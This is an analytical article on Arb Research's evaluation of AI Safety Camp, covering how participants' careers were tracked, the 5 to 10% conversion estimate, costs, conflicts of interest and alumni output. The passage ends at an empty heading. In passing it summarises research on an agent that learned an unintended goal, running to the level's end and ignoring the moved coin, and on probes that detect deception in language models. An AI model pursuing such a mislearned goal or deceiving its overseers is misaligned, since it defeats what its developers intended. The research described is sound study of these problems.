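# What happened to AI Safety Camp participants, according to Arb Research's evaluation

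## The camp, the evaluation and how the data were gathered

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit programme for newcomers to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Participants work part-time in small teams on a research project for weeks or months. The camp has run since 2018, and its eleventh edition ended in April 2026. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *AI Safety Camp*, it is meant for students and early-career researchers, but people also join from established careers. Erik Leklem, who joined a 2026 team from a US government career in national security, wrote on the camp's fundraising page that it had been a big part of the decision to move into AI safety full-time.

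In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research published *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a study of what became of the people who took part. They estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not have joined the field without the camp. They based this estimate on a search of public records for 101 people and a questionnaire that 24 people answered.

### From ten-day retreats to online teams

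The first edition brought five teams to Gran Canaria for ten days in April 2018. In its account of the event, AI Safety Camp described the goal as an "on-ramp" for future researchers. Beginners would start on concrete work that might lead to published papers, at a time when few experts were free to train them. For the second edition, near Prague that October, AI Safety Camp planned a longer preparation period, with seven weeks in online study groups of three to five people before ten intensive days together. Each team was meant to finish with a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. A third edition followed in Madrid in 2019.

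The organisers had planned AISC 4 for Toronto but moved it online in May 2020, still as a ten-day event. AISC 5 (2021) and AISC 6 (2022) were also online and lasted between four and five months. AI Safety Camp described a four-month camp in which teams settled on a research proposal, prepared together online, worked in intensive sprints and presented their findings at a closing online weekend. One team looked at whether grouping a neural network's neurons or weights into modules makes the network easier to interpret. The camp has stayed online apart from AISC 7, a small invitation-only retreat near Prague in October 2022.

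Mentors picked the topics in AISC 6. Since AISC 8, in the first half of 2023, a research lead has proposed each project, picked the team and led it. Leads need an idea and some research experience, according to the invitation to lead a project in the 11th edition, where AI Safety Camp calls the role "project lead". The organisers help turn the idea into a plan before the lead reads the team applications. Since leads need not be established researchers, the organisers no longer compete for the time of a few well-known mentors, and the camp could grow. AISC 9, in 2024, had 159 participants and a staff of two, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

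The 11th edition ran from 10 January to 27 April 2026, with 27 projects and about ten hours of work a week, according to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. The projects AI Safety Camp announced included a YouTube channel about losing control of AI, a simulation of markets in permits for large training runs, and work on "probes", simple classifiers that monitor a model for worrying behaviour. For the 12th edition, AI Safety Camp sought up to $126,000 for organisers' salaries and project costs, or up to $180,000 in total to also plan further ahead and hire another organiser. Recruitment has since resumed, with team applications listed as open from 13 to 29 November 2026 in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). In early December, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* analysed the camp's public project list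 together with those of three other programmes, including MATS, a selective, full-time programme with established mentors, which some camp alumni go on to attend.

### Why the evaluators counted new researchers

Sam Holton led the evaluation, Misha Yagudin co-wrote it, and David Mathers and Patricia Lim collected the data. They had to choose what to count, because a camp like this could do good in several ways: it might produce useful papers, introduce future colleagues to each other, or help someone get a job. Holton and Yagudin looked at all of these but made new researchers their main measure. Their argument starts from a formula that they adapted from economists' models of growth:

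Field productivity = (number of researchers) × (researcher effort) × (researcher productivity) × (researcher allocation)

Effort is roughly how many hours people put in. Productivity is the quality of work a researcher produces in a given time. Allocation measures how well researchers are matched to projects, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

Holton and Yagudin set the last three factors aside for three reasons. First, each factor has a ceiling, since a day has only so many hours and allocation cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of researchers can keep growing. Second, a short camp probably does not change anyone's effort, productivity or allocation for long. Third, all three factors are very hard to measure.

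The argument from ceilings is the weakest of these. It comes from the study of growth over very long periods, but a donor deciding about one camp is asking about a small change now. Because the formula is a product, a 1% gain in any factor raises the total by 1%. In a field of 500 researchers (an invented figure), five more people of average ability would add as much as a 1% improvement in everyone's productivity, and a distant ceiling doesn't change that. The other two reasons are stronger, but they don't show that the effect was small, only why the evaluators could not measure one or did not expect it to last.

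In a comment on the published report, someone speaking for MATS wrote that much of that programme's value lies in speeding up people who might have entered the field anyway, and that some MATS alumni credit AISC with helping them learn to lead research. A count of new researchers misses both effects. Arb replied that the evaluators had treated effects they could not model or measure well as negligible, to keep the estimate conservative. Leaving out benefits does make the estimate more conservative, but the evaluators treated possible harms the same way, and leaving those out makes the camp look better.

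The formula also doesn't account for differences between new researchers. Holton and Yagudin declined to judge the quality of research because, they said, it is often unclear how much a piece of work helps safety and how much it makes AI more capable. They used simpler measures, such as the number of publications, and called those measures flawed.

### The survey and the tracking

The survey went to participants of all editions, and 24 responded, about 10% of the 249 whom Holton and Yagudin took as the total. (The organisers count 251 over the first eight editions.) Not all 24 answered every question. The survey asked about people's involvement in AI safety before and after the camp, what the camp had done for their careers and skills, and what it could do better. To encourage honesty, the evaluators promised not to share anecdotes without permission. The evaluation therefore gives summaries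 and a few named examples, and readers cannot check most of the individual stories.

Nine in ten participants did not answer the survey, so it cannot give reliable rates for participants as a whole. It is useful for the reasons people give, because respondents can say whether the camp made the difference, which a publication list cannot show.

To offset the bias in who answers surveys, the evaluators also looked up the careers of 101 participants in AISC 4 to 6, whether or not they had replied. They searched for participants who had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, excluding the camp project and any follow-on work from it. They then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, and judged which of the rest had plausibly changed course after attending. The initial search followed a nearly mechanical rule, but the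 second step depended on judgement, and Holton and Yagudin did not publish detailed criteria for it.

Arb chose AISC 4 to 6 because enough time had passed for later work to appear, and because all three were online, which should reduce differences due to location and organisation. The evaluators added in the comments that the earlier in-person camps had probably drawn people with a stronger prior interest, since AI safety was then more obscure. The choice is sensible but has two limits. AISC 6, the largest of the three, had ended only about a year and a half before the evaluation came out, so its participants had the least time to publish. Also, none of the three used the research-lead format, so the tracking is evidence about a kind of camp that the organisers had already replaced by the time Arb reported.

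Holton and Yagudin also do not say whether the 101 are everyone in those editions. The number matches neither of the organisers' own counts for AISC 4, 5 and 6, which are 104 people accepted and 91 who joined. It may come from the acceptance lists, since the evaluation elsewhere gives 32 participants for AISC 4, which is how many the organisers accepted, though only 24 of them joined. If the 101 include people who never took part, any rate calculated from them will be somewhat too low for those who did. They might equally include the teams' outside collaborators.

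Holton and Yagudin stated four assumptions:

- More AI safety research is a good thing. They noted that this fails if the research is ineffective or itself adds to the risk from AI.
- The camp does no harm to its participants or to the field.
- Researchers who were already established get nothing from the camp afterwards.
- Bringing in new researchers is the camp's most important effect.

The evaluators also listed three problems. People who apply to the camp are already interested in AI safety, so someone who starts publishing afterwards may have been about to do so anyway. People who are very pleased or very displeased are more likely to answer surveys. And the samples are small, which makes most of the estimates noisy. The first problem is the most serious because a larger sample would not fix it. The evaluators had no comparison group, such as rejected applicants, so they had to use each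 participant's career history or own account to judge what that person would have done without the camp.

### Who paid, and who commented

The camp's organisers commissioned the evaluation and paid Arb $10,000 for it from money they had raised separately. Arb's two directors have friends in the community and took part in the camp themselves, Gavin Leech in the first edition and Yagudin in the second. In a conflict-of-interest note marked as a later edit, Holton and Yagudin called Holton's investigation independent but disclosed that both directors and the two current organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, had been able to comment on the report before publication.

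The organisers also needed a good result from the evaluation. The reference entry *AI Safety Camp* lists roughly $600,000 in grants to the camp. Of this, $290,000 had come by July 2022 from the Future Fund, which was financed with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed, the organisers froze $255,000 in case creditors claimed it back, and they ran AISC 9 as volunteers. When they publicly appealed for money to run a tenth edition, they quoted the evaluation's estimate of the cost per new researcher.

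In the debate under that appeal, one critic argued that people very rarely say strongly negative things about whoever is paying them, and that only a long record of visibly neutral paid reports would change this expectation. An organiser replied that the payment was a one-off, whatever Arb reported. The critic thought this helped only a little, because people feel indebted to a client and expect to meet again, and because Arb would have other clients. When a reader asked about commissioning something similar, Arb said it wanted more work of this kind.

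The organisers said in their defence that they had asked for neutral research, repeated the request in an opening call, and had not tried to influence the result. They had lacked the staff to run their own follow-up study and wanted to test their beliefs about the camp. According to Ellen, Leech had deliberately stood back and appointed Holton because Holton had no connection with the camp. Holton also reported expecting almost no real career changes and being surprised to find several. Ellen still conceded that readers should treat the report with some scepticism and look for unsound premises.

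The conflict of interest affects the survey more than the tracking. Leech was one of the 24 respondents and one of the handful who called the camp pivotal to their move into AI safety, and the evaluation presents Leech as typical of the researchers the camp produces. In such a small group, one answer from a director of the evaluating firm is a noticeable share of the evidence. The tracking covers later editions than the ones Leech and Yagudin attended, and someone else could repeat the publication search, at least for participants whose names are public. The final step of the tracking is more open to bias, because the evaluators had to decide case by case whose change of direction looked plausible.

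## Counting the participants who became AI safety researchers

The estimate that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp depends mostly on eight people. Holton and Yagudin narrowed the 101 tracked participants down to these eight, then used the survey as a check.

### From 101 participants to eight

The evaluators found some written work on AI or AI safety by 67 of the 101 people, a broad category that included posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers share their work. They found a publication for 48 people. Holton and Yagudin give this as 48.5%, but 48 out of 101 is 47.5%, so either the count or the percentage is slightly off, though this doesn't affect the later steps.

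Of the 48 people, only 21 passed the evaluators' test, which required that they first published after the camp and on something other than their camp project. The other 27 had presumably either published before the camp or produced nothing beyond their camp project and its follow-ups.

| Group | People | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Any written work on AI or AI safety | 67 | 66.3% |
| At least one publication on AI or AI safety | 48 | 47.5% |
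| No publication before the camp, at least one unrelated to the camp project afterwards | 21 | 20.8% |
| Plausible change of career towards AI safety | 8 | 7.9% |

Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that crediting the camp with all 21 would be optimistic. Their second, more conservative step removed people with earlier research experience and left eight. They do not say how many of the other 13 had such experience and how many they ruled out on other grounds.

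Arb's researchers name two of the eight. They gave Fabien Roger, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as an example of a typical new researcher. They thought Alex Mallen, then at the research group EleutherAI, had achieved the most. Both were still in the field in late 2026. Roger had moved to the AI company Anthropic, according to MATS's *Anthropic* page, and MATS's *Redwood Research* page lists Mallen on the staff at Redwood. Both now mentor newcomers in MATS.

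The evaluators thought the camp had mattered less for Rai (Michael) Pokorny, a Google software engineer who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved that team in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Pokorny was still at the company in March 2026, when *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), a paper he co-authored, released a dataset for training language models to put a developer's rules above conflicting requests from users.

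All three people were still doing relevant work more than two years after the evaluation came out. But the evaluators had picked them as success stories and did not name the other six in the group of eight. A lasting career also doesn't show that the camp caused it.

### From 7.9% to a range

The survey suggested a higher rate. Four of the 24 respondents, or 16.7%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start work in the field. Holton thought this was probably too high, given who tends to answer surveys. If none of the people who didn't respond had become researchers because of the camp, the rate would be only 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

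Holton and Yagudin considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these figures. Holton then estimated a rate of 5 to 10% for a camp "run as is" and put 70% confidence on it, which leaves a 30% chance that the true rate lies outside the range. (The estimate also assumes that results from the older editions carry over to the newer format.)

The 1.6% is too low, even as a worst case. The tracking found eight plausible cases in three editions, so if every other edition had produced none, the rate would still be eight out of 249, or 3.2%.

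The evaluators did not publish margins of error. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to show how far chance could have moved a small count, runs from about 4 to 15% for the eight out of 101 and from about 7 to 36% for the four out of 24 (own calculation). The intervals treat the people counted as a random draw from everyone the camp might attract. They do not account for any mistakes the evaluators made in judging careers, or for the possibility that satisfied participants were more likely to fill in the survey.

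This makes Holton's range look too narrow. At 70% confidence, the same formula gives about 6 to 11% for the tracking, which is about as wide as Holton's 5 to 10%. At the stated confidence, Holton's range therefore allows for almost no error other than chance, although the final step of the tracking relied on judgement. A few wrong judgements would move the rate outside that range. It drops to just under 5% if three of the eight would have become researchers anyway, and rises to almost 11% if the evaluators wrongly ruled out three of the 13.

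### Why the count may be too high

Many participants might have entered the field without the camp. The evaluators had no comparison group, so they relied mainly on earlier research experience to judge who would have. This is an imperfect guide, because a software engineer with no publications may have decided on a career in AI safety a year before applying, and a machine learning researcher may never have considered one.

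The evaluation also counts publications on any AI topic, so someone who wrote a first paper on image recognition after the camp would be among the 21. This affects the 20.8% more than the 7.9%, because the evaluators were looking for a turn towards AI safety when they picked the eight. Still, one publication is a low standard for calling someone a researcher, and the tracking did not test whether people stayed in the field.

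Participants also often attend several programmes. In a comment on the evaluation, one alumnus wrote that they got their start in the field through the camp after leaving a job. During the same four months, they spent time in EleutherAI's online community and took an introductory course. They then did two rounds of MATS and about a year of independent research on a grant. The camp, the course and MATS could each reasonably count this person as a success. If every programme counted its new researchers this way, the total would exceed the number of people who had joined the field.

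### Why it may be too low

The rule against follow-up work was meant to stop the camp project from counting as evidence of a new career, but it can also exclude people for whom the camp worked especially well. In the debate over the camp's funding in early 2024, an alumnus of the 2022 camp wrote that their project was essentially still going on at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Anyone who continued their camp project in this way and published nothing else would not be among the 21.

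The count also leaves out people who moved to AI safety from other AI research, who may be the most useful recruits because they need less training. The tracking would also miss participants who went into policy or began running training programmes and never published anything. Holton and Yagudin were estimating new researchers, so leaving out organisers fits their aim, but it means 7.9% is not the share of participants who found work in AI safety.

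Much AI safety research also appears informally. The evaluators counted LessWrong posts as written work, but apparently not as publications. MATS did count them as publications in a 2024 survey of its alumni, and 45% of respondents had published one, more than any other type. Nineteen of the 101 camp participants had written something on AI or AI safety but had no publication. A broader definition of publication might have added some of them to the 21, though it might also have removed people who had been posting before they joined.

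Most of these omissions concern people outside the evaluators' definition of a new researcher. But the eight might have become researchers without the camp, and this doubt directly affects the central claim because it can only lower the count.

### A similar count at BlueDot

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, published a similar count in 2024. It had offered 342 people places on its 2022 course. From their applications, BlueDot judged that 18 were working on AI safety at the start. Two years later, it searched online profiles, surveyed alumni and estimated that 123 were working roughly full-time on AI safety.

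The increase of 105 people is about 31% of those accepted, four times the camp's 7.9%. But the 31% figure comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, so it includes everyone who would have found a job in the field anyway while the field was growing. It also covers all kinds of AI safety work. The closest figure for the camp would be the share of participants who later worked in the field for any reason, which the tracking did not measure.

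BlueDot then tried to isolate the effect of the course with a different test from Arb's, looking at the career plans people had described when they applied. Of the 105, 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety and 20 had shown no such interest. BlueDot believed that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. Twenty out of 342 is 5.8%, which is within Holton's range.

That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the two organisations filtered out different people. Arb removed those with research experience and kept those with firm plans, and BlueDot did the reverse. If the camp's eight had been like BlueDot's 105, only one or two would have entered the field without having already planned to. But BlueDot's test is probably too strict in one respect, because many people who plan to change career never do, and a course or camp may decide whether they do. Arb could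 have reported how many of its eight had already planned to enter the field, at least for those whose applications the organisers had kept.

### What a new researcher costs

To estimate the cost of each new researcher, Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. A rate of 5 to 10% means five to ten new researchers, who would cost $6,000 each with the small budget and high rate, or $60,000 each with the large budget and low rate. The summary gives only the two middle results, $12,000 and $30,000, and AI Safety Camp repeated that narrower range in its appeal for donations. The $12,000 figure assumes that a small budget goes with a low rate, and the $30,000 figure assumes that a large budget goes with a high one. The evaluators had no evidence for either pairing, so the full range is safer to use. Later, when they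 compare creating a researcher with funding an existing one, they put the cost of a new researcher at about $40,000 without explaining the figure. None of these estimates includes participants' time or the cost of any training they still need afterwards.

The evaluators compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports AI safety work. By their rough calculation, LTFF grants for people learning to do AI safety research averaged $53,000 a year, and funding a working researcher cost about $80,000. They concluded that the camp was competitive even if every training grant produced a new researcher. That holds for most of their range of cost estimates for the camp, but not at $60,000.

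Ryan Kidd of MATS objected in the comments to comparing the $40,000 with the $80,000. Kidd argued that a funder cannot simply choose between producing researchers and paying them if there must be researchers before anyone can pay them. Kidd thought the field mainly lacked training and mentorship rather than money.

### Speeding people up

Kidd also said that MATS prioritizes speeding people up over converting them because training a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and much of the knowledge passes directly from a few experienced mentors. MATS also advises applicants to take an introductory course first. Kidd thought the field's growth depended on having enough people who can plan and lead research, and that the evaluation was wrong to leave out the camp's role in training them.

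Holton agreed with much of this. Holton replied that MATS is a next step for many camp participants, so the programmes complement each other and comparing their cost per researcher directly would be misleading. Holton called the training of research leads a good subject for a follow-up study, which would need a model of how students and mentors work together. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, rejected the idea of a single pipeline. Linsefors wrote that people come to the camp at very different stages, and that someone led a project one year and was a team member on another the next.

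The MATS survey measured acceleration by asking alumni of the first four rounds about their publications, and 72 people (46%) responded. Ten per cent of respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months, while 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. So even in a programme designed to speed people up, more respondents credited it with making a paper happen than with bringing one forward. This doesn't mean that most alumni became researchers because of MATS, since someone can miss out on one paper and still become a researcher, and "possibly" is a weak claim. MATS still emphasises speed, and wrote in an announcement for its winter 2027 intake that it had "accelerated" more than 630 researchers.

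Counting years of research would put both effects on one scale. Holton tried this in the comments, assuming each new researcher contributes ten years of work. At $30,000 per researcher, that gave 333 years of research per million dollars. Another commenter, Joel Becker, pointed out that the Center for AI Safety model Holton was borrowing from discounts future work by 20% a year, so even an endless career is worth only five years of present work. Holton cut the estimate to about 75 years, partly because of this discount and partly by leaving out research engineers, and added that a three-year delay before someone starts would halve it.

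With a discount that steep, an early start is valuable. Getting someone into the field six months sooner is worth about a tenth as much as recruiting a new person who starts at once (own calculation). If a camp of 100 people converts five to ten of them, getting 50 others to start six months sooner would add about the same value as five more conversions. Holton and Yagudin don't estimate how many participants entered the field sooner because of the camp, or how much sooner.

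## Jobs, publications, grants and organisations after the camp

Of the 24 survey respondents, 17 (70.8%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Holton and Yagudin add that one respondent had left the field and one still hoped to enter it. They do not describe the situation of at least five others.

The survey asked about "current work and/or side-projects", so the 17 may include both full-time researchers and people who spend a few evenings a month on a project. The result also can't be generalised to all participants, because 225 of them did not reply. The share of all participants active in AI safety could be anywhere from 7%, if none of those 225 were, to 97%, if all of them were (own calculation). Even an accurate figure would not measure the camp's effect, since eight of the 24 respondents had begun moving into the field before they joined. The evaluators did not report how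 many of the 101 people tracked had jobs in the field.

### Adding up the positions

For jobs, Holton and Yagudin relied on a list that AI Safety Camp's organisers had compiled to raise money for the tenth edition. It covers all editions up to then and gives the number of positions at each organisation, without names or dates. For example, it includes three jobs at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and four jobs and two founders at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

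The organisers published a longer version when they raised money for the 11th edition, in an appeal that they launched in late 2024 and were still editing in 2025. The entries in the two lists add up as follows (own count):

| Type of position | List quoted in the evaluation | List in the appeal for AISC 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 22 | 29 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 |
| Internships | 7 | 7 |
| Scholars | 4 | 4 |
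| Founders | at least 13 | at least 16 |
| Total | at least 47 | at least 57 |

The 22 jobs equal 9% of the 251 people who took part in the first eight editions, and all 47 positions equal 19%, but neither figure is a placement rate. Someone who did an internship at Google DeepMind and then took a job at Conjecture would be counted twice. Other people are missing because the organisers could only list what they knew about. In a forum version of the same appeal, AI Safety Camp acknowledged that it had not done a comprehensive survey. The organisers had at first missed several of the alumni at Apollo, for instance, and corrected the number after one of them pointed this out.

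The list includes positions at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but the organisers don't regard every position on it as a success. They consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and are "seriously concerned" about jobs at other companies building advanced AI. A donor who thinks safety researchers are most useful inside those companies might value these entries most.

The list affected how people read the evaluation. Commenting on Arb Research's report, Ben West wrote that the number of alumni with jobs at relevant organisations was surprising and impressive. Holton also used the list in estimating research years per dollar, and assumed after "eyeballing" it that half of the new researchers become scientists rather than engineers. Neither West's impression nor Holton's assumption was based on data that Arb had gathered.

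In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen claimed that the camp had led to 43 jobs and that alumni had founded ten organisations. The longer list has ten entries that include a founder, which matches the second number, but its job counts don't match the first. Plain jobs come to 29, everything except founders comes to 41, and jobs plus founders come to 45. The older list gives 43 if you leave out the four scholars and count contracts, internships and founders as jobs. Ellen may have carried that total over without updating it, or the match may be a coincidence. Either way, 29 is the safer number for jobs in the ordinary sense.

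Two of the seven jobs that the organisers added are at Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Two more are at Timaeus, a research group, and the other three are at MATS, AI Standards Lab and the European Network for AI Safety. The longer list still omits at least one job. In a comment on the appeal, Marcel Mir, a law graduate who joined AISC 9, called the camp a gateway into AI governance and reported being about to start work at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. When AI Safety Camp raised money for the 12th edition in 2026, it cited its record of jobs and new organisations but gave no new totals.

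### The six papers

The evaluation's list of "important publications" also comes from the organisers. The six papers on it began in AISC 1, 2, 5 and 6.

The best-known paper is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by a team from AISC 5 and their collaborators. In one experiment, they trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still play well, but it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The paper appeared in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

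*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* started in the first camp, in 2018, and appeared at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in 2021. Linsefors is a co-author. The paper is about situations where the outcome depends on an agent's policy as well as its action, for example because someone has predicted what the agent will do. The team proved that a common type of learning agent can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available given that policy. In some environments, such an agent can never settle on the policy that would bring it the most reward.

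For *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, two AISC 6 participants and their mentor surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States. Respondents disagreed strongly on moral questions such as abortion, but most liked the idea of settling policy through a process of reflection, such as democracy or a debate between well-meaning experts. The other three papers cover detecting faulty reward signals, how governments make AI policy, and agents that pursue several goals at once while avoiding very bad results on any of them.

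In the debate over the camp's funding in early 2024, a critic objected that all but two of these papers dated from 2021 or earlier. The critic described the two exceptions as a paper in a second-tier journal and a workshop paper, and thought that participants in AISC 7 and 8 had already had time to publish. The critic also argued that, because a few researchers account for much of the impact, the total value of alumni's research would be a better measure than the number of new researchers, but did not have time to estimate it.

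The critic's count depends on the date used for *Goal Misgeneralization*, which first circulated in 2021. By formal publication date, three of the six papers are from 2022, and one of those appeared at a top conference. But this doesn't resolve the critic's main worry, because the work came from a 2021 camp.

Better evidence about the newer camps comes from papers outside the six. A team from AISC 8 released *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* in December 2023. In the appeal for the 11th edition, Ellen added an AISC 9 paper that appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, on altering an open model so that others cannot easily retrain it for harmful purposes. Papers can also take years to appear. The Newcomblike paper came three years after the first camp, and at the time of the debate AISC 8 had been over for less than a year.

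Linsefors replied that most of the camp's value comes from what people learn, so the papers from camp projects are a poor way to judge it. Many alumni publish elsewhere later. Linsefors gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the *Reflection Mechanisms* paper and later co-founded Apollo Research. Ellen added that the organisers don't push teams to aim for selective journals or conferences, and that LessWrong posts should count too. Ellen accepted papers as a "sanity check", and agreed that a fall in papers, grants and jobs relative to the size of later camps would be concerning.

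This is a fair defence of a training programme for beginners, but it makes the camp's value depend on alumni's later research, which nobody in the debate had measured. Linsefors agreed that counting that research would be worthwhile but thought it would take much more work. Linsefors was also unsure how far the most successful alumni would have got without the camp. Holton and Yagudin did not assess research quality, but made doing so their top suggestion for further study. They warned that it could change their tentative conclusion that creating new researchers is slightly better value than funding a typical project.

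In the debate's one comparison of quality, the critic rated an AISC 8 team's post on "soft optimization" (limiting how hard an AI system pursues an imperfect goal) slightly below one of the critic's own posts, which had taken nine person-weeks. The critic guessed that the team had spent 24 person-weeks. A team member estimated 12 to 15 and pointed out that the team were beginners working part-time. The two agreed that the team's work had been slower, but one reader's opinion of one post is weak evidence of quality.

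### What the tenth edition produced

The organisers received 405 applications for the 32 projects of AISC 10, which ran from January to April 2025. In September, AI Safety Camp published the teams' own summaries of their work. These summaries are more recent than anything in the evaluation and cover the research-lead format, which the tracking did not.

Several teams had clear findings:

- One tested whether language models could work out invented scientific laws in a toy world. The leading models could, though not reliably.
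- Another looked for signs that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, plans ahead when it writes code. The model often improvised one word at a time, even on tasks where earlier work had found planning in other models.
- A third found that linear probes were about as good at detecting deception as a second language model acting as judge. Apollo Research had reached a similar result at about the same time. The team submitted its work to a workshop after about six weeks.
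- A team working on soft optimization compared two ways of keeping an agent close to a safe reference policy. Its versions of a method called quantilization, which had received little practical testing, did better than the usual approach in both settings it tried.

Other projects were less finished. A team of more than 20 people who studied how models process numerical data reported only preliminary results. One group got stuck while training a tool it needed for its analysis. Another found small correlations between brain signals and a language model's activity but said it needed more experiments to confirm them. Some projects were never intended as research, including a campaign whose members handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months.

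Beginners had help with some of this work. Abram Demski, an established researcher, led a project on trust that consisted largely of weekly lectures and individual meetings, and two of its participants became co-authors of Demski's paper.

The summaries show that recent teams can produce research within a few months, which is evidence against the suspicion that the camp had stopped producing it. But the teams were summarising their own work, and submitted papers may still be rejected. The organisers also say that projects led to follow-up grants and helped people move into full-time AI safety work, but they don't say how many.

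### Follow-up grants

Holton and Yagudin write that follow-on projects raised roughly $600,000, with a median first grant of $20,000. Both figures agree with the organisers' list of nine projects, which totals $613,000. The first eight editions had 74 teams, so about one team in eight is on the list. Three projects received $535,000, or 87% of the total (own calculation).

By the time of the appeal for the 11th edition, the total had risen to $1.4 million across 11 projects. One AISC 8 team working on policy proposals for high-risk AI received $584,000 more, which was three quarters of the increase. The team appears to have become AI Standards Lab.

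Another $305,000 went to a project led by Ellen, which argues that advanced AI cannot be made safe. The same appeal also lists this money under Ellen's credentials. The project took part in the camp, but it is weak evidence of what newcomers go on to achieve. Without the $305,000, the total would be a little under $1.1 million.

The totals also omit some grants. An alumnus of AISC 6 told the organisers that their list lacked the grant for the team's work on modularity in neural networks. They added a first grant of $125,000, but the later grants the alumnus mentioned are still missing.

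### Organisations with roots in the camp

The ten organisations in Ellen's count have very different connections to the camp. AI Standards Lab, which helps write technical standards for AI, has the closest connection. Holton and Yagudin call it a direct result of camp work, and a member of the original AISC 8 team wrote that it would not exist otherwise. Ariel Gil, who works there, thought European AI standards would have been "a lot weaker" without it.

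Apollo Research has a less direct link to the camp. Two alumni were among its founders, and some of its early research grew out of a camp project. Lucius Bushnaq began the modularity work in AISC 6 and continued it for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo. But much of Apollo's work did not start at the camp, and Bushnaq credits the camp with his career in the field rather than with Apollo's existence.

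The organisers say that Arb Research came out of "camp conversations". Leech and Yagudin attended different editions, so they did not meet as teammates, but they may have met through other alumni. AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, came from the camp's staff. Linsefors started it, and JJ Hepburn joined after taking part in AISC 3 and helping to organise AISC 4.

For other organisations on the list, the only visible link to the camp is that a founder once attended. Jamie Bernardi, a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, worked in AISC 5 on agents that ask for help when unsure, which has little to do with running BlueDot's introductory courses. The camp may still have given such founders contacts or confidence, but the organisers offer no evidence of this for most of the ten organisations.

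Three of these alumni estimated how much time the camp had saved them, which Arb did not measure. Gil thought full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later without the camp, Hepburn at least 18 months later, and Bushnaq a year or more later, if at all. All three were writing in support of the camp's fundraiser, so they are probably among the people the camp helped most.

### Moving on to other programmes

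The evaluation does not count the participants who went on to MATS or a similar programme. Kidd and Holton wrote in the comments that some had gone on to MATS, but neither gave a number. Linsefors said Arb was asking alumni who had attended several programmes how much each had mattered, and would publish the answers in a second report.

Jacques Thibodeau is the only alumnus whose full path appears in the comments. He went from the camp to MATS and then received a research grant. Ellen had not known about any of this and added it to the organisers' records. Thibodeau later returned to lead a project in AISC 9.

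One person told MATS in its alumni survey that they were working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp after finishing MATS. A former baseball data analyst changed careers in 2025 after taking part in AI Safety Camp and BlueDot's courses, and now works for MATS.

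## How participants rated the camp, and whether editions differed

About half of the 24 people who answered Arb's survey said the camp had influenced their move into AI safety. Four called it pivotal to starting alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and another eight called it a nudge in a direction they were already heading. Holton and Yagudin also counted eight who had begun the move before the camp and used it to help them along. These may be the same eight people, but the evaluators don't say.

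Later in the evaluation, Holton and Yagudin refer to five respondents who called the camp pivotal, without explaining why this differs from the earlier count. Using five would raise the survey's conversion rate from 16.7% to 20.8%, and the worst-case rate from 1.6% to 2.0%.

### What respondents got out of it

The survey asked people to rate the camp's value for their career from 1 to 5. Of the 23 who answered, seven (30%) gave it a 5, meaning it had greatly helped. At least two of those seven did not call the camp pivotal to their start in the field. Holton and Yagudin don't discuss the other 16 ratings, or the answers to a similar question about research skills and understanding of AI safety.

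Arb Research had no practical way to tell whether a camp project had led to a particular job, so it asked whether people had mentioned the project in job applications. Fourteen of 20 had. This is weak evidence that the project helped, since people early in their careers tend to list whatever relevant experience they have. Two of the 14 thought their camp work had been crucial to getting AI safety grants or jobs, which is more informative, but two is a very small number.

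The median respondent had been in touch with five other people from the camp since it ended, and several had been in touch with 10 to 15. Two respondents had started AI safety collaborations with people they met there, separate from their camp projects. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 63% said they had met a research collaborator through the programme. The survey questions differ, and a full-time, in-person programme should produce more contacts than a part-time online one.

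In written answers, participants mostly said they liked working with like-minded teammates and having support to start a project. Very few reported bad experiences, and those concerned disappointing projects or poorly organised teams. Arb published only a summary of these answers. MATS asked its alumni directly whether the programme had harmed any of their career outcomes and published some of the replies, including one from a person who came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community.

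A little more criticism of the camp came out in January 2024, when Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors (2024) appealed for donations in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. Linsefors mentioned a participant in the previous camp who regretted joining because they could have learned more doing something else. Another alumnus wrote that the camp helped them learn that policy research was not for them, while their research partner became a professional researcher. Finding out early that a field is a poor fit is useful, but a count of new researchers doesn't include this benefit.

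### The two named respondents

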